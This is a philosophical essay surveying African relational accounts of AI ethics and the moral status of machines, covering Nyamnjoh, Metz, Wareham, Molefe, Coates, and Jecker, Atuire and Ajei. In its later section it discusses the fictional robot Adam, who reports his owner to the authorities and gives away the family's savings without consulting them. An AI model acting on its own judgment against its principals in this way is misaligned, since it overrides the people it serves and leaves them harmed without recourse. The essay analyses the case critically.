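# Anye Nyamnjoh and African relational accounts of AI: Metz, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei

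## Nyamnjoh's argument about Ubuntu in AI ethics

Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh is a political theorist who studies how African thought could inform the ethics of new technology. He holds a PhD in Politics and International Studies and is a senior research officer at the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab. According to his university profile, he coordinates a programme of webinars, retreats and residencies on that subject. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, pays for the programme. In a second university profile, he names personhood, justice and moral responsibility among the concepts he wants African scholarship to inform.

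In his main writing on artificial intelligence, Nyamnjoh asks what difference it makes when AI ethicists turn to Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition, as some have done. Other philosophers have used African relational thought to ask which beings matter morally. Thaddeus Metz, of the University of Pretoria, has a theory of what makes a being matter in this way, which has implications for machines. Nancy Jecker, Caesar Atuire and Martin Ajei have asked whether social robots, which talk with people and keep them company, matter morally.

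### Ubuntu, moral status and personhood

People often sum up Ubuntu in the phrase "a person is a person through other persons". They mean that nobody becomes who they are alone, and also that people owe one another care, solidarity and a share in the work of the community. Writers who contrast Ubuntu with "Western" ethics usually mean liberal ethics, which starts from separate individuals with their own rights and choices.

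Nyamnjoh's complaint is largely that writers on AI do not show how their conclusions follow from human interdependence. Someone might agree that everybody depends on others for language, upbringing and a sense of self, and still think that each adult should decide alone what happens to their medical records.

In *Jecker and Atuire’s African reflections on being a person*, Metz defines moral status as what entitles a being to moral treatment for its own sake. If dogs have moral status, for example, someone who kicks a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour. On a relational account, a being has this status because of its relationships or its capacity for them, while more familiar accounts base it on an inner trait, such as reason or the ability to feel pain.

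African philosophers use "personhood" in two senses. Some mean a moral achievement, which human beings earn to a greater or lesser degree by how they treat others, so a cruel adult may not be much of a person. Others mean the highest moral status, which nearly everyone thinks a newborn baby has, even though the baby has not yet earned anything. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* bases human dignity on a "normative conception of personhood" and argues that current uses of AI undermine it. Nyamnjoh lists "relational personhood" among the themes that writers draw from Ubuntu. He does not choose between the two senses, and has little need to, because the persons he writes about are all human.

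### Where the discussion stalls

In *Beyond a buzzword*, an essay published on the blog Afrika Techno Policy on 6 July 2025 and reposted by the University of Cape Town in September, Nyamnjoh describes a pattern he sees across the literature. An author opens with a problem in AI: biased systems, loss of privacy, opaque decisions, the absence of African voices from global debates, or data colonialism, in which distant firms extract people's data on terms that repeat colonial patterns. The author then presents Ubuntu, a philosophy of interdependence, as a counterpoint to an individualist one. At that point, Nyamnjoh writes, "the discussion often stalls". The author affirms care, solidarity, harmony and shared responsibility but leaves the hard questions largely unaddressed.

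Nyamnjoh doesn't object to the openings, which he calls "crucial diagnoses", or to the values. But he thinks the work doesn't yet show how Ubuntu changes our understanding of who holds power when firms and states turn people's lives into data. Nor does it show that Ubuntu leads to different institutions, or to a different response to the political economy of AI (who owns the systems, who does the work, who profits) from the one that existing talk of sustainability, fairness or responsibility already recommends.

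Nyamnjoh's argument suggests a rough test, although Nyamnjoh does not present it as one. If "fairness" could replace "Ubuntu" in a paper's recommendations without any of them having to change, the African philosophy in the paper contributed nothing to them.

Nyamnjoh distinguishes between Ubuntu as a "general ethical orientation" and as a "critical method". Suppose a hospital wants to sell patients' scans to a company that trains diagnostic software. A writer who takes Ubuntu as an orientation will urge the hospital to care for its patients and respect their community. The hospital can agree and keep using the same consent form. A writer who takes Ubuntu as a method will ask whether the patients who sign the form are the right people to decide, at least on their own, and the hospital cannot answer that question by showing more care.

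The evidence in this part of the essay is weak. Nyamnjoh writes of "many texts" but names none, so a reader cannot check whether they stall where he thinks they do. Papers that open in the way he describes are easy to find. In *The Ubuntu Way*, Odero, Nderitu and Samuel (2024) start by observing that ethical frameworks for AI in health research often rest on individualist Western philosophies, and they propose bringing in Ubuntu so that the frameworks fit African communities better. But a paper with real institutional proposals could open the same way. The pattern is an informed reader's impression, given in a blog essay, and only a survey of the literature could show how common it is.

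### What a real reframing looks like

Nyamnjoh does name exceptions, and he develops the one about privacy and consent most fully. He begins with what he calls the dominant liberal model of data governance, in which privacy is a personal right to control access to one's data. Consent is a discrete transaction in which the company asks, the individual agrees, and the agreement makes the collection legitimate. The model assumes that a well-informed individual can choose freely how others use the data.

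Relational thinkers object that data is hardly ever about one individual, and Nyamnjoh separates this objection into social, epistemic and political strands. The social strand is that data about one person affects other people. To use an example that is not his, a woman who sends a saliva sample to a genetic testing firm also discloses a good deal about her brother, who never consented. The epistemic strand is that the knowledge comes from many people's data together. A system that predicts diabetes learns from patterns across thousands of records and almost nothing from any single one, and a clinic or an insurer can then apply it to people who never contributed data. The political strand is that the use of data often reinforces existing inequalities, and can do so even when every individual involved has consented.

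It follows that individual consent cannot by itself justify taking the data, provided we add a premise that Nyamnjoh leaves unstated. The premise is that a person's consent can waive only that person's own claims, which few liberals would deny. If the brother has a claim over what the firm learns about him, his sister cannot waive it by signing.

Nyamnjoh then applies the point to data colonialism. A critic who accepts the liberal model can object when a foreign firm takes data without permission, but not once people have signed consent forms. Nyamnjoh argues that this consent is part of how the extraction works. It serves as a "contractual license to extract", and can do so only because the model treats each person's data as separate from everyone else's and theirs alone to give away. Once people are understood as socially embedded, individual permissions no longer justify moving a population's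 data abroad, because doing so affects everyone in it. On this view, the firm has obligations not only to those who signed but also to other people linked to them by the data, to the communities that live with the infrastructure, and to later generations.

This is a substantive change, and the word "fairness" would not easily achieve the same thing. The argument shows that individual consent is not sufficient, but not that it is unnecessary, and a patient might keep a veto under any collective scheme. Nyamnjoh goes further when he describes privacy as shifting from individual control to "collective ownership", and when he mentions with approval a proposal for a data commons, in which a community governs its data as a shared resource and does not trade it as a commodity. Somebody then has to speak for the community, and some members will disagree with that person. A person with HIV whose neighbours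 vote to share the clinic's records may want individual control back. Nyamnjoh writes of collective processes of responsibility and oversight but does not describe one, so the essay does not resolve this difficulty.

It is also unclear how much credit Ubuntu deserves for the reframing. Nyamnjoh himself attributes it to relational frameworks "like but not limited to Ubuntu", and he mentions feminist ethics alongside it. Nothing in the argument about the saliva sample depends on southern African philosophy. In the privacy case, which is his best, Ubuntu changes the analysis, but not in a way that no other tradition would. The essay mostly supports holding Ubuntu only to the weaker standard of changing the analysis, since he wants it to improve on the frameworks of sustainability, fairness and responsibility, and he seems content for other traditions to support the same changes.

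### Feminism, the environment and missing procedures

Nyamnjoh takes his remaining examples from work he cites as Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025). Aimee van Wynsberghe is a professor at the University of Bonn who works on "sustainable AI", the study of the environmental and social costs of building, running and discarding AI systems. Modestha Mensah, a philosopher at the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, has done research with van Wynsberghe's group. Mensah gave a talk in June 2024 for the German federal agency for civic education (bpb), *Feminist African Ethics for sustainable AI*. She aimed to show how closely Africa is involved in making, using and disposing of AI, how exposed African women are to the damage, and what an ethics of care, responsibility and communality could add.

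The feminist paper that followed, "Sustainable AI Meets Feminist African Ethics", appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics*. In *Reading Feminist AI From the Global South*, Payberah summarises its thesis that judging whether AI is sustainable means considering unpaid care work and unequal power between men and women, as well as emissions and electronic waste. Nyamnjoh highlights the mines and e-waste sites that the AI supply chain needs, which often displace or harm rural women who farm and look after families.

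Nyamnjoh most admires the paper for criticizing Ubuntu as well. Patriarchal readings of the tradition can reproduce women's marginal position, and appeals to communal harmony do little for women when that harmony keeps them subordinate. Mensah and van Wynsberghe use African feminist ethics to rework Ubuntu so that it attends to power between the sexes and to obligations in particular settings. Nyamnjoh sees this as their contribution to AI ethics. It also fits his idea of a critical method well, because such a method should be able to find fault with more than Western individualism.

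He credits work under the same citation with a second reframing, of environmental harm. (The citation may cover two papers. Jahaziel Osei Mensah, at the University of Bonn's Institute for Science and Ethics, has also worked on an African ethical approach to the sustainability of AI.) Policy documents usually describe environmental harm in terms of carbon, energy and depleted resources. In the account Nyamnjoh reports, nature is a living entity in a chain of relations that includes ancestors, deities and future generations, and damage to it is a "cosmological transgression", a rupture in a spiritual order. Care for the environment is therefore a duty rather than a policy preference. This argument may not persuade readers who do not believe in that order, and a regulator would have trouble turning it into permit conditions.

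The same work's treatment of "ethical dumping" is easier to apply in other contexts. The term refers to placing data extraction and digital waste sites in Africa because regulation there is weak. Critics usually object that somebody did not consent or did not comply with the rules. As Nyamnjoh reads them, Mensah and van Wynsberghe see a breach of solidarity between regions and generations. The two views differ when a government, fully informed and acting within its own laws, agrees to take another continent's discarded servers. A critic concerned only with consent and compliance would have no objection, but on the Ubuntu view, the people who sent the servers may still have wronged those who live near the waste.

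Nyamnjoh calls this reframing deep and forceful but faults it for being "light on procedural detail", since it does not spell out how its values would reshape governance structures or policy tools. This criticism is more serious than his mild tone suggests, because he had faulted the weaker literature for lacking, among other things, different institutions and governance practices. His good examples, including the privacy case, change how one describes a wrong, but none yet gives officials specific steps to take.

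Nyamnjoh ends the essay by saying that other scholars should ask both whether Ubuntu is present in a piece of work and "what it is allowed to do". The second question covers whether Ubuntu changes what is at stake, whether it yields other forms of reasoning, obligation or governance, and whether it challenges the authority of the dominant approaches. He fears that authors instead cite it merely to signal that their ethics is pluralist and African.

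### From concepts to power

On 22 October 2025, Nyamnjoh gave a seminar in the philosophy department at Stellenbosch University titled *Ubuntu in AI Ethics: From cultural representation to political resistance*. In the abstract, he observes that debates often reduce Africa's contribution to a single invocation of Ubuntu. He grants that this may give African thought some standing in the field, but warns that it "risks tokenism if uncritically applied". He proposes using Ubuntu to "shift power" and question systemic inequities.

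That requirement is stricter than those in most of the July essay. A philosopher could show that privacy is relational and persuade every ethics committee on the continent without changing who controls the data centres, the capital and the technical standards. This would be a real reframing by the essay's standard, but it looks unfinished by the seminar's.

In a programme article from December 2025, *Shaping the future of technology ethics from Africa*, Nyamnjoh (2025) presents ethics as "worldmaking". Technologies help to shape the moral and political worlds people live in, so the ethicist has to ask what kind of world a technology brings about and who flourishes in it. This view helps to explain why Nyamnjoh asks so much of an ethical idea. A list of communal values at the end of a paper will seem inadequate to someone who thinks of ethics this way. One of the programme's retreats brought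 together scholars from Africa and Latin America to compare their experiences of AI and colonialism and to look for forms of solidarity against extractive technology.

Nyamnjoh repeats the demand about power in an article written with the political theorist Scott Timcke, *The stories shaping Africa's AI future*. Africa Is Country published it on 7 July 2026, according to the University of Cape Town's repost. Nyamnjoh and Timcke sort public talk about AI in Africa into eight "frames" and ask whom each puts at the centre of moral concern and what it obscures. In the "African renaissance" frame, for example, AI lets the continent skip industrialisation. This frame centres on the planner of the developmental state and obscures debt and dependence. The sovereignty frame puts the state in charge of infrastructure and rules, but a state that declares its authority may still rent its computing from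 foreign companies.

Ubuntu is one of the eight frames. Nyamnjoh and Timcke write that at its strongest it raises the question of "what kind of human subject AI presupposes and produces", and centres on a person formed by relations of community and mutual recognition. At its weakest, they write, it is "symbolically reparative and romantic", adding an African vocabulary to AI ethics "without redistributing authority over infrastructure, capital, or standards".

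One might reply that moral vocabulary has never redistributed capital, and that this is a job for parliaments, unions and courts. The article leaves some room for this reply. Every frame in it has a blind spot, and Nyamnjoh and Timcke think that frames draw on one another, as when advocates of sovereignty borrow from the anti-colonial critique of extraction. Ubuntu could presumably work with other frames in this way, supplying the reasons for a redistribution that others carry out. Nyamnjoh and Timcke do not say this, or which institutions would have to change hands for the Ubuntu frame to count as more than symbolic, so Nyamnjoh's own work still has the gap he found in Mensah and van Wynsberghe's.

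*Beyond a buzzword*, the seminar abstract and the article with Timcke do not mention Metz or Jecker, or discuss whether machines have moral status. All three present machines as things that people own, build and are harmed by, and the person Ubuntu describes in them is a patient, a farmer or a worker.

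## Metz's theory of moral status and its application to machines

Nyamnjoh assumes that the patients and workers he writes about matter morally, whereas Metz asks what makes any being matter morally. A theory of moral status has to explain which beings we owe what philosophers call direct duties, and why. A vandal who destroys a football, for example, breaches a direct duty to its owner but only an indirect duty concerning the ball.

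In *An African Theory of Moral Status* (2011), Metz argues that moral status comes in degrees. A bus driver who must hit either a mouse or a person should hit the mouse, and Metz thinks the best explanation is that the person has a higher moral status, although the mouse has some. The main Western theories have trouble explaining this difference in degree. Kantians base status on reason, which leaves the mouse with none. Utilitarians base it on the capacity for pleasure and pain, or for satisfied preferences, which mice and people both have. Metz wants a single property that mice have a little of and people have a lot of, and he proposes the capacity for communal relationships.

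### Communal relationships

Metz draws this idea from African thinkers such as Steve Biko and Desmond Tutu, who treat life in community as a great moral good. He calls the theory African because the idea is prominent in African thought, though not unique to it, just as baseball is American even though the Japanese also play it.

For Metz, a communal relationship combines identity with solidarity. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as a "we" and coordinate their behaviour to reach shared ends. They show solidarity when they help each other for the other's sake and feel better or worse depending on how the other is doing. Ashley Coates, a philosopher at the University of the Witwatersrand, notes in *Sentience, Communal Relations, and Moral Status* (2025) that Metz requires some of both. Colleagues in a corporation may work as a "we" without caring about each other's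 good, and a philanthropist may care about strangers without feeling that they belong together. A good family has both identity and solidarity, a combination Metz says English speakers would call friendship, or love in a broad sense.

A being can take part in such a relationship as a subject or as an object. It can be a subject if it can think in terms of "we", seek shared ends, sympathise with others and act for their sake. It can be an object if ordinary human beings could count it as one of "us", share its goals, sympathise with it, and harm or benefit it, even if it cannot respond. A being that can be both has full moral status and what Metz calls dignity, while one that can only be an object has partial status.

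Metz calls the theory "modal-relational" because it bases moral status on the relationships a being could have, whether or not it has them. If status required actual membership of a community, a hermit or a prisoner in solitary confinement would have none. Metz therefore asks what a being could do "without changes to" its nature. Someone who is asleep, drunk or unwilling to sympathise still has the capacity for such relationships, but a being genetically unable to act for others' sake lacks it.

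Metz also distinguishes capacity from potential. An early foetus may develop the capacity for friendship but does not yet have it. Metz says he chose capacity because he thinks early abortion is permissible and infanticide is wrong. He does not discuss the difficulty this choice creates for software. An update can give a program new abilities, and it is unclear whether the update changes the program's nature or only removes an obstacle to a capacity it already had.

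### An adult, an infant, a dog and a rock

A typical adult can love and be loved, and so has full status. So does a cruel adult, provided they could have acted otherwise. Cruel adults may do badly at personhood, understood as a moral achievement, but we can still wrong them. Metz makes an exception for the extreme psychopath, who cannot care about anyone and so can only be an object of friendship. Such a person has a status between that of other adults and that of animals.

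A newborn infant cannot yet be a subject, but it can be an object more easily than a late foetus can, because it cries, looks people in the eye and is outside the womb, where others can help it. The infant therefore has partial status, higher than the foetus's but apparently lower than its mother's. Many readers will find this hard to accept. Metz could raise the infant's status by counting potential, but he would then have to raise the embryo's status too.

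Dogs are also objects. People can share a dog's goals, feel for it and make its life better or worse. If humans who knew all the facts were much more able to befriend dogs than mice, dogs would have the higher status. The difference has to be large. Metz compares levels of status to orbits, and if dogs were only slightly better than cats at friendship with us, the cats would be "pulled into" the dogs' orbit.

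Nothing can go well or badly for a rock, so nobody can show it solidarity, and it has no moral status. Metz draws the same conclusion about redwood trees, although he thinks we may have other reasons to protect them.

Metz applies this ranking in a chapter of Tosam and Masitera's *African Agrarian Philosophy* (2023). He argues that it is wrong to sacrifice the urgent interests of a being with partial status for the trivial interests of one with full status, which rules out hunting for sport and testing cosmetics on animals. When urgent interests conflict, the being with full status comes first.

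### Wareham on artificial persons

Neither the 2011 paper nor the 2023 chapter discusses machines. In his commentary on Jecker and Atuire, Metz mentions robots only among the topics he has no room to discuss. Maiyane's *Robots and dignity from an Afro-communitarian perspective* (2024), a doctoral thesis that Metz co-supervised, starts from the charge that some uses of AI undermine human dignity, which is a different problem from whether machines have moral status.

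Metz comes closest to the question of machines' moral status when he answers critics who call his theory speciesist. In the 2023 chapter, he writes that a non-human being would have the same moral status as severely incapacitated human beings if it had a nature like ours and we could commune with it as well as we can with them. He does not say that such a being would have to be biological.

In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* (2025), a reply to critics, Metz makes points about genetic engineering that also bear on machines. He would not want a spouse whom someone had engineered to be loving, and he thinks engineered people would deserve less credit for acting well. The same worry seems to apply to AI models, since companies train them to be friendly. However, the worry is about virtue and the value of a relationship, and Metz does not say that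 engineered people would have a lower moral status. Someone could accept everything he says about them and still think we owe duties to a machine that cares about us.

C. S. Wareham, a philosopher at Utrecht University, applies Metz's theory to machines in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood* (2023), a reprint of a 2021 article. Wareham uses "person" for a being with the highest moral status and asks when an AI would be one. Some African accounts seem to reserve this status for members of the human species, and Wareham rejects them as arbitrary. Metz's account favours humans only in practice, because they are the only beings we can confidently call subjects and they identify most easily with one another.

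Wareham first considers whether a machine that behaved exactly as a caring human being does could be a subject. An objector, following the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, would say that it only simulates care, because a program manipulates symbols without understanding them. Wareham does not claim to refute this, and argues only that we should treat such a machine as a subject, for two reasons. First, giving a being too little moral status is worse than giving it too much. Slaveholders, who gave human beings too little, made a far worse mistake than the ancient Egyptians, who gave cats too much. Second, the philosopher Mark Bedau calculated that an unthinking device able to pass as human in conversation would have to store more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe. Wareham infers that a machine that consistently passes our tests is unlikely to be a fake.

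Neither reason is strong enough. Bedau's figure makes sense for a device that looks up a stored answer to every possible conversation. Language models now converse sympathetically at length with vastly less storage, because they generalise from what they have learned. So they are certainly not giant look-up tables, but we still do not know whether they care about anyone. As for the argument from mistakes, granting too much moral status can also do harm. Suppose rescuers can save either a dog or a robot that seems to care for people. Under Metz's ranking, they should save the robot if it is a person, but if they save it and it is not a person, they have let the dog die for no good reason.

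Wareham then turns to objects, arguing from the premise that human beings can identify with artificial beings and already do. As evidence, Wareham notes that audiences pity the robot in the film *Chappie* and share the anger of Maeve, an artificial woman in the series *Westworld*, and cites research in which people treated robots as companions and partners. These attachments may be misguided, since the robots do not return them, but on Metz's theory an object does not have to reciprocate.

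The premise is plausible, but its support is limited. Viewers of *Westworld* see human actors playing characters written to have feelings, so their reaction shows only that we could befriend a machine we believed had a mind. Metz, however, compares what humans could do with full information about a being, and some people's attachment to a companion robot might not survive learning how it works. An object must also be something we can benefit or harm, and affection for a robot does not give it a life that can go better or worse. Wareham mostly needs the premise for machines that are already genuine subjects, and it does remove an obstacle in those cases.

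Basing moral status on human responses raises a further difficulty. In a footnote, Metz lists objections he has yet to answer, including that cute animals might have a higher status than ugly ones. Manufacturers can choose a robot's face and voice. If those choices made people much more able to befriend the robot, the theory would seem to imply that they also raised its moral status, unless Metz can explain why appearance is not part of a being's nature.

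If Wareham is right, researchers have to think about what they would owe artificial persons before creating any. Wareham worries that people would fear, envy and exclude them, and suggests that welcoming them might be a condition of our own personhood, understood as a moral achievement.

### Moral behaviour and the ethics of personhood

Wareham's conclusion is conditional, but Xu (2025), in *An Afro-Communitarian Relational Theory of AI's Moral Status*, argues that some AI can have moral status to the extent that it can commune with others and they can commune with it. On Xu's account, different kinds of AI have different degrees of status, depending on their communal capacities. To support this, Xu combines Afro-communitarian ethics with a cognitive perspective to argue that AI can engage in moral behaviour and have moral dispositions.

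One of Metz's cases offers some support for arguing from behaviour. He thinks that many autistic people, whom he describes as less capable of empathetic awareness and sympathetic emotion, still have full dignity because they coordinate with others, do what is likely to benefit others and act for others' sake. Someone defending the moral status of machines could say that AI systems already do the first two. Acting for someone's sake is harder to establish because it concerns a motive. A navigation system reliably helps drivers without doing so for their sake, and the same might be true of a more versatile assistant.

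Moral behaviour also doesn't show whether a machine can be an object, since we can imagine one that acts for our sake although nothing ever goes well or badly for it. Metz gives full moral status to beings that can be both subjects and objects, partial status to those that can only be objects, and none to those that can be neither. He has no category for a subject that cannot be an object, presumably because every subject he considers is an animal of some kind. He might deny that such a machine is possible, since a being that sympathises with others seems to have good and bad experiences of its own. Otherwise he would need to extend the theory to cover it.

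Motsamai Molefe, a South African philosopher, reached the opposite conclusion from a different starting point, the idea of personhood prominent in African philosophy. In a conference talk, *Personhood, Animals And Robots In African Philosophy*, Molefe (2019) argued that an ethics of personhood excludes robots from the moral community for more or less the same reasons that it excludes animals. Wareham relies on a theory that includes animals, so Molefe's argument does not refute Wareham's. Molefe's argument for excluding robots can also be no better than the argument for excluding animals, so anyone who thinks that kicking a dog wrongs the dog has reason to doubt both.

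### Molefe's Martians and Metz's replies

Two years before the talk, Molefe (2017), in *A critique of Thad Metz's African theory of moral status*, objected that Metz makes moral status depend on human beings, so that a dog has it only because people could befriend it. Molefe thinks that parts of nature matter independently of human beings, and that this view is widespread in African thought. Metz replies that being valuable for its own sake is different from having moral status. A piece of music, for example, can be good in itself without our owing it anything. He adds that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things, such as its rarity.

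To press the point, Molefe imagines Martians who are friendly among themselves but cannot interact with us. Metz accepts that they would have no moral status in relation to us, because we cannot owe anything to beings we can neither help nor harm. This is convincing for beings we cannot affect. But in the 2011 paper Metz also considers aliens whom we could rescue but who could not be friends with us, and he is inclined to rank them below aliens who could. A machine that could befriend only other machines would be in the same position as the aliens who could not be friends with us. We could still destroy it, and it is not obvious why its inability to befriend humans should count against it.

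Molefe then supposes that humanity has died out and the Martians have moved to Earth, and argues that they would surely owe duties to each other and to the animals. Metz concedes this and limits his theory to the duties of human agents. So even if Wareham is right about artificial persons, the theory does not cover what they would owe one another, or us.

Molefe also questions Metz's ranking of severely incapacitated human beings above animals with the same mental abilities. Metz had pointed out that we do much more for these people than for such animals. Molefe answers that parents do more for their own children than for other children, but this doesn't mean other children matter less. Metz replies that he is comparing how people in general treat different kinds of being, which is evidence of how well they can commune with each kind. He adds that incapacitated humans are more like us in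 their nature. The first part of this reply is risky when applied to machines, because many people confide in a chatbot every day but have never spent an hour with a pig. If actual treatment were good evidence of the capacity to commune, chatbots might have a higher moral status than pigs.

Molefe's last objection is that the theory gives no status to the dead. Metz is unsure that they have any, and suggests that a person who mistreats a corpse may instead wrong the relatives, or the person who once lived. For readers who disagree, he suggests that perhaps we can still think of a dead body as part of a "we", and that this might be enough for partial status. If so, a family that regards its household robot as one of "us" could make the same claim for the robot, whether or not it feels anything.

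### Whether the theory needs sentience

Metz normally rules out such claims by requiring that an object of friendship have a welfare, a life that can go better or worse for it. He allows that solidarity can include helping something be a good example of its kind, but only if it also has a welfare. Otherwise, he says, knives might have moral status, since a knife can be a good or bad knife.

Coates argues that the extra condition of sentience is unnecessary. Metz requires identity as well as solidarity. A collector may care about a knife's sharpness for the knife's own sake, which is a kind of solidarity, but no ordinary person thinks of themselves and a knife as a "we". The capacity for relationship therefore already excludes knives. Coates adds that people do form communal bonds with some non-sentient things. African environmental philosophers describe human beings as members of one community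 with plants, soil and water, and the American philosopher Paul Taylor described how a naturalist who studies a single plant for long enough can come to see the world from its point of view. On this version of the theory, plants have some moral status, though less than sentient animals, and the inanimate parts of nature have even less.

Coates does not discuss AI, and excludes knives and other artefacts from moral status because people cannot identify with them. Wareham, however, argues that people already identify with robots. If both are right, a companion robot could qualify for moral status without feeling anything, provided that its owner also cares about its being a good robot for its own sake. Coates might reply that we identify with nature because we evolved alongside other living things and depend on them, and that we share no such history with robots. That history explains how people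 come to identify with plants, but Coates's version of the theory does not require it.

Metz's condition may not be needed to exclude knives, but it matters for companion robots because it lets him say that people can be mistaken about what they have befriended. But it doesn't necessarily exclude every machine without feelings. Some philosophers hold that a being's welfare consists in having its preferences satisfied. If they are right, and if a system that pursues goals has preferences, its life might go better or worse even though it feels nothing.

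## Jecker, Atuire and Ajei on the moral standing of social robots

Metz thinks a robot can be an object of friendship only if its life can go better or worse for it. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2022), Jecker, Atuire and Ajei drop this condition. Jecker is a bioethicist at the University of Washington, and Atuire and Ajei are philosophers at the University of Ghana. They argue that a robot would be a person if it joined a human community and behaved well there, whether or not it felt anything. Like Wareham, they use "person" only for beings with high moral status, which often includes a right to life.

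Their two main examples come from novels, which show robots living among people.

### Klara

In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is a solar-powered "artificial friend" to Josie, a seriously ill girl. Josie's mother has already lost one child and hopes Klara could take Josie's place if Josie died. A scientist, Mr Capaldi, assures her that the result would really be Josie. Klara comes to think he is wrong. She says he had searched for something special inside Josie, when it was "inside those who loved her".

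Jecker and her co-authors agree that Klara could not become Josie, because even a perfect copy would be a second individual. But Klara might still be a person, as Josie is. On their reading of Ubuntu, someone is a person if they perform honourably in social roles, give to the community, and receive its love. Klara is a loyal friend to Josie and grows close to her family. Her technical powers matter little. The manager of the shop that sold her admits that she never felt towards the more advanced B3 models as she did towards Klara's generation.

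The philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that human beings become persons gradually, as a community incorporates them. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei suggest that robots could progress in a similar way, so that we would owe more to a robot that had spent years with a family than to a new one.

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei join the two senses of personhood that Metz keeps apart. They treat personhood as a moral achievement, earned through good conduct, that gives a being the highest moral status. This has an awkward result for human beings, because a newborn has shown no loyalty or generosity. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei say that people become persons "not at first, and not inevitably". Although they insist that human beings who are not persons remain objects of moral concern, their account still seems to make Klara a person but not the newborn.

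### Adam

In Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me*, Charlie owns a robot named Adam and hopes that the two of them and his girlfriend, Miranda, will be a family. Years earlier, after Miranda's closest friend was raped and killed herself, Miranda lied in court to convict the rapist. Adam discovers the lie and reports it, and Miranda goes to prison. He also gives to charity the money he has earned for the couple by trading online, which leaves them broke and ruins their plan to adopt a small boy, Mark. Charlie smashes Adam's head with a hammer. Alan Turing, who in the novel has lived to build such machines, tells Charlie that Adam was sentient.

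Many Western theories would class Adam as a person. A utilitarian needs only sentience. A Kantian, in the authors' summary, needs sentience, rationality and the ability to reason from moral principles, and Adam has them all. It is unclear whether Klara would qualify on either theory. On the authors' version of Ubuntu, a person must commune with others and have pro-social virtues such as loyalty, compassion and humility, and these together are enough. Adam fails because he judged the people around him from outside and showed them no mercy. (In a table comparing the theories, the authors also mark rationality as necessary under Ubuntu. That is consistent only if nobody can commune or be kind without it.)

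The contrast between the robots is less sharp than Jecker, Atuire and Ajei need it to be. They report that Charlie and Miranda later missed Adam and agreed that he had cared for them in his own way, so he had formed some ties. They also do not treat him as a mere object, like a robotic vacuum cleaner. They cite the view of the Bulsa, a Ghanaian people, that anything that has a relationship with human beings deserves some respect. In their view, people may reprogram, restrain or even destroy a dangerous robot, but Charlie was wrong to attack Adam in a rage.

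The objection that a machine only simulates care applies to Klara too. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei answer that nobody understands consciousness well enough to base moral status on it, and that many traditions do not require consciousness for moral status. African communities recognise duties to ancestors for as long as the ancestors remain connected to the living, and some Western environmental philosophers extend moral concern to plants and ecosystems. These examples show that many people think things without feelings can matter, but not that such things can be persons. Someone may owe something to a forest or a dead grandfather without giving either the same moral status as a living child. The grandfather was also once conscious, so the duty to him may not extend to things that never were.

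### Saving a human or a robot

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei say that a rescuer who can save either Klara, a robot, or Josie, a human, should save Josie, other things being equal, whether the rescuer is a human or a robot. They reject explaining this by the special ties within the "human family", since that would allow robots to save other robots first. They prefer the explanation that moral status depends on how well a being relates to humans.

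This reason does not clearly favour Josie. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei test it with Klara-Q+, an imagined robot that can relate to Josie better than any human can. By their own measure, Klara-Q+ should rank above human beings, but they rank her below because "our standpoint is a human one". A human standpoint might explain why we measure moral status by relations with humans, but not why the being that does best on that measure should rank below humans.

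Jecker, Atuire and Ajei think their view makes sense of how people already behave. American forces in Iraq used robots called PackBots to defuse explosives. Soldiers reportedly awarded medals to damaged robots, organised missions to recover them and held funerals for them. Yet commanders readily sent the robots into danger to spare human lives. The soldiers evidently grew attached to the machines and still valued people more. But a PackBot cannot be anybody's friend in the way Klara is, so the military's treatment of PackBots is a poor guide to how we should treat her.

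Jecker, Atuire and Ajei allow an exception in rare cases. If the choice were between saving Klara and saving an unreformable Adolf Hitler or Slobodan Milošević, they would save Klara. They explain in the 2022 paper that other things are not equal here, because these men destroyed human communities, and that factors besides moral status can override the usual preference.

### Gordon's objections

The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon responded in the same journal with *The African Relational Account of Social Robots: a Step Back?* (2022). He writes in a note that robots like those the paper discusses would be entitled to moral and legal personhood, though perhaps only in the distant future. He therefore agrees that robots could be persons but disputes the grounds. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei answered him in *Two Steps Forward* (2022).

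Gordon objects to the claim that intelligence matters morally only when it serves social life. He points out that a machine applies its intelligence to everything it does. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei accept this but say that it does not affect their view. They are right, because we can praise a surgeon for using steady hands to operate without praising the use of those same hands to pick locks. Gordon would need to show that intelligence matters morally whatever its use, and his point about machines does not show that.

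Gordon does better on the meaning of "pro-social". He thinks that Adam was right because lying under oath is wrong, and that the family suffered because they failed to see this. If Ubuntu denies that Adam is a person, he says, then the framework is "deeply wrong". Jecker, Atuire and Ajei reply that Miranda lied out of loyalty and to protect others, that Adam harmed his family deliberately, and that he never gave them a chance to discuss his plan. The last point is a good criticism of Adam. But they also say that the man Miranda lied about killed her friend, whereas in the original paper the friend takes her own life. The man had also already served his sentence when Adam went to the authorities.

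More importantly, the reply does not settle whose good counts as "social". According to the original paper, a robot that helped its human companions commit terrible crimes would not be a person, however well it fitted in with them. So loyalty to one's household is not enough, and the good of the wider community must count too. Adam told that community the truth and gave it a great deal of money. Even if he acted badly, that alone would not show that he loses the highest moral status. We might think a man heartless for reporting his wife's perjury without thinking he has less of a right to life.

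Gordon also questions the priority that Jecker, Atuire and Ajei give to humans. He finds it arbitrary to prefer a robot to Hitler but not to someone who has killed fewer people, and asks whether they would judge African warlords as harshly. They reply that they would, and name Charles Taylor and Joseph Kony. They now defend their choice of cases by saying that pro-social robots are persons and those who commit genocide are not, which differs from the reason given in the paper. They add that the number of victims is not decisive, since Adam killed nobody and still failed to be a person.

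This reply makes the difficulty worse. If Adam's conduct disqualified him, the same conduct should disqualify a human being. A rescuer would then have to save Klara and leave behind a man whose only offences were reporting his wife and giving away the family's savings. The original paper described the circumstances for preferring a robot as highly improbable, but many families include someone who has behaved in similar ways.

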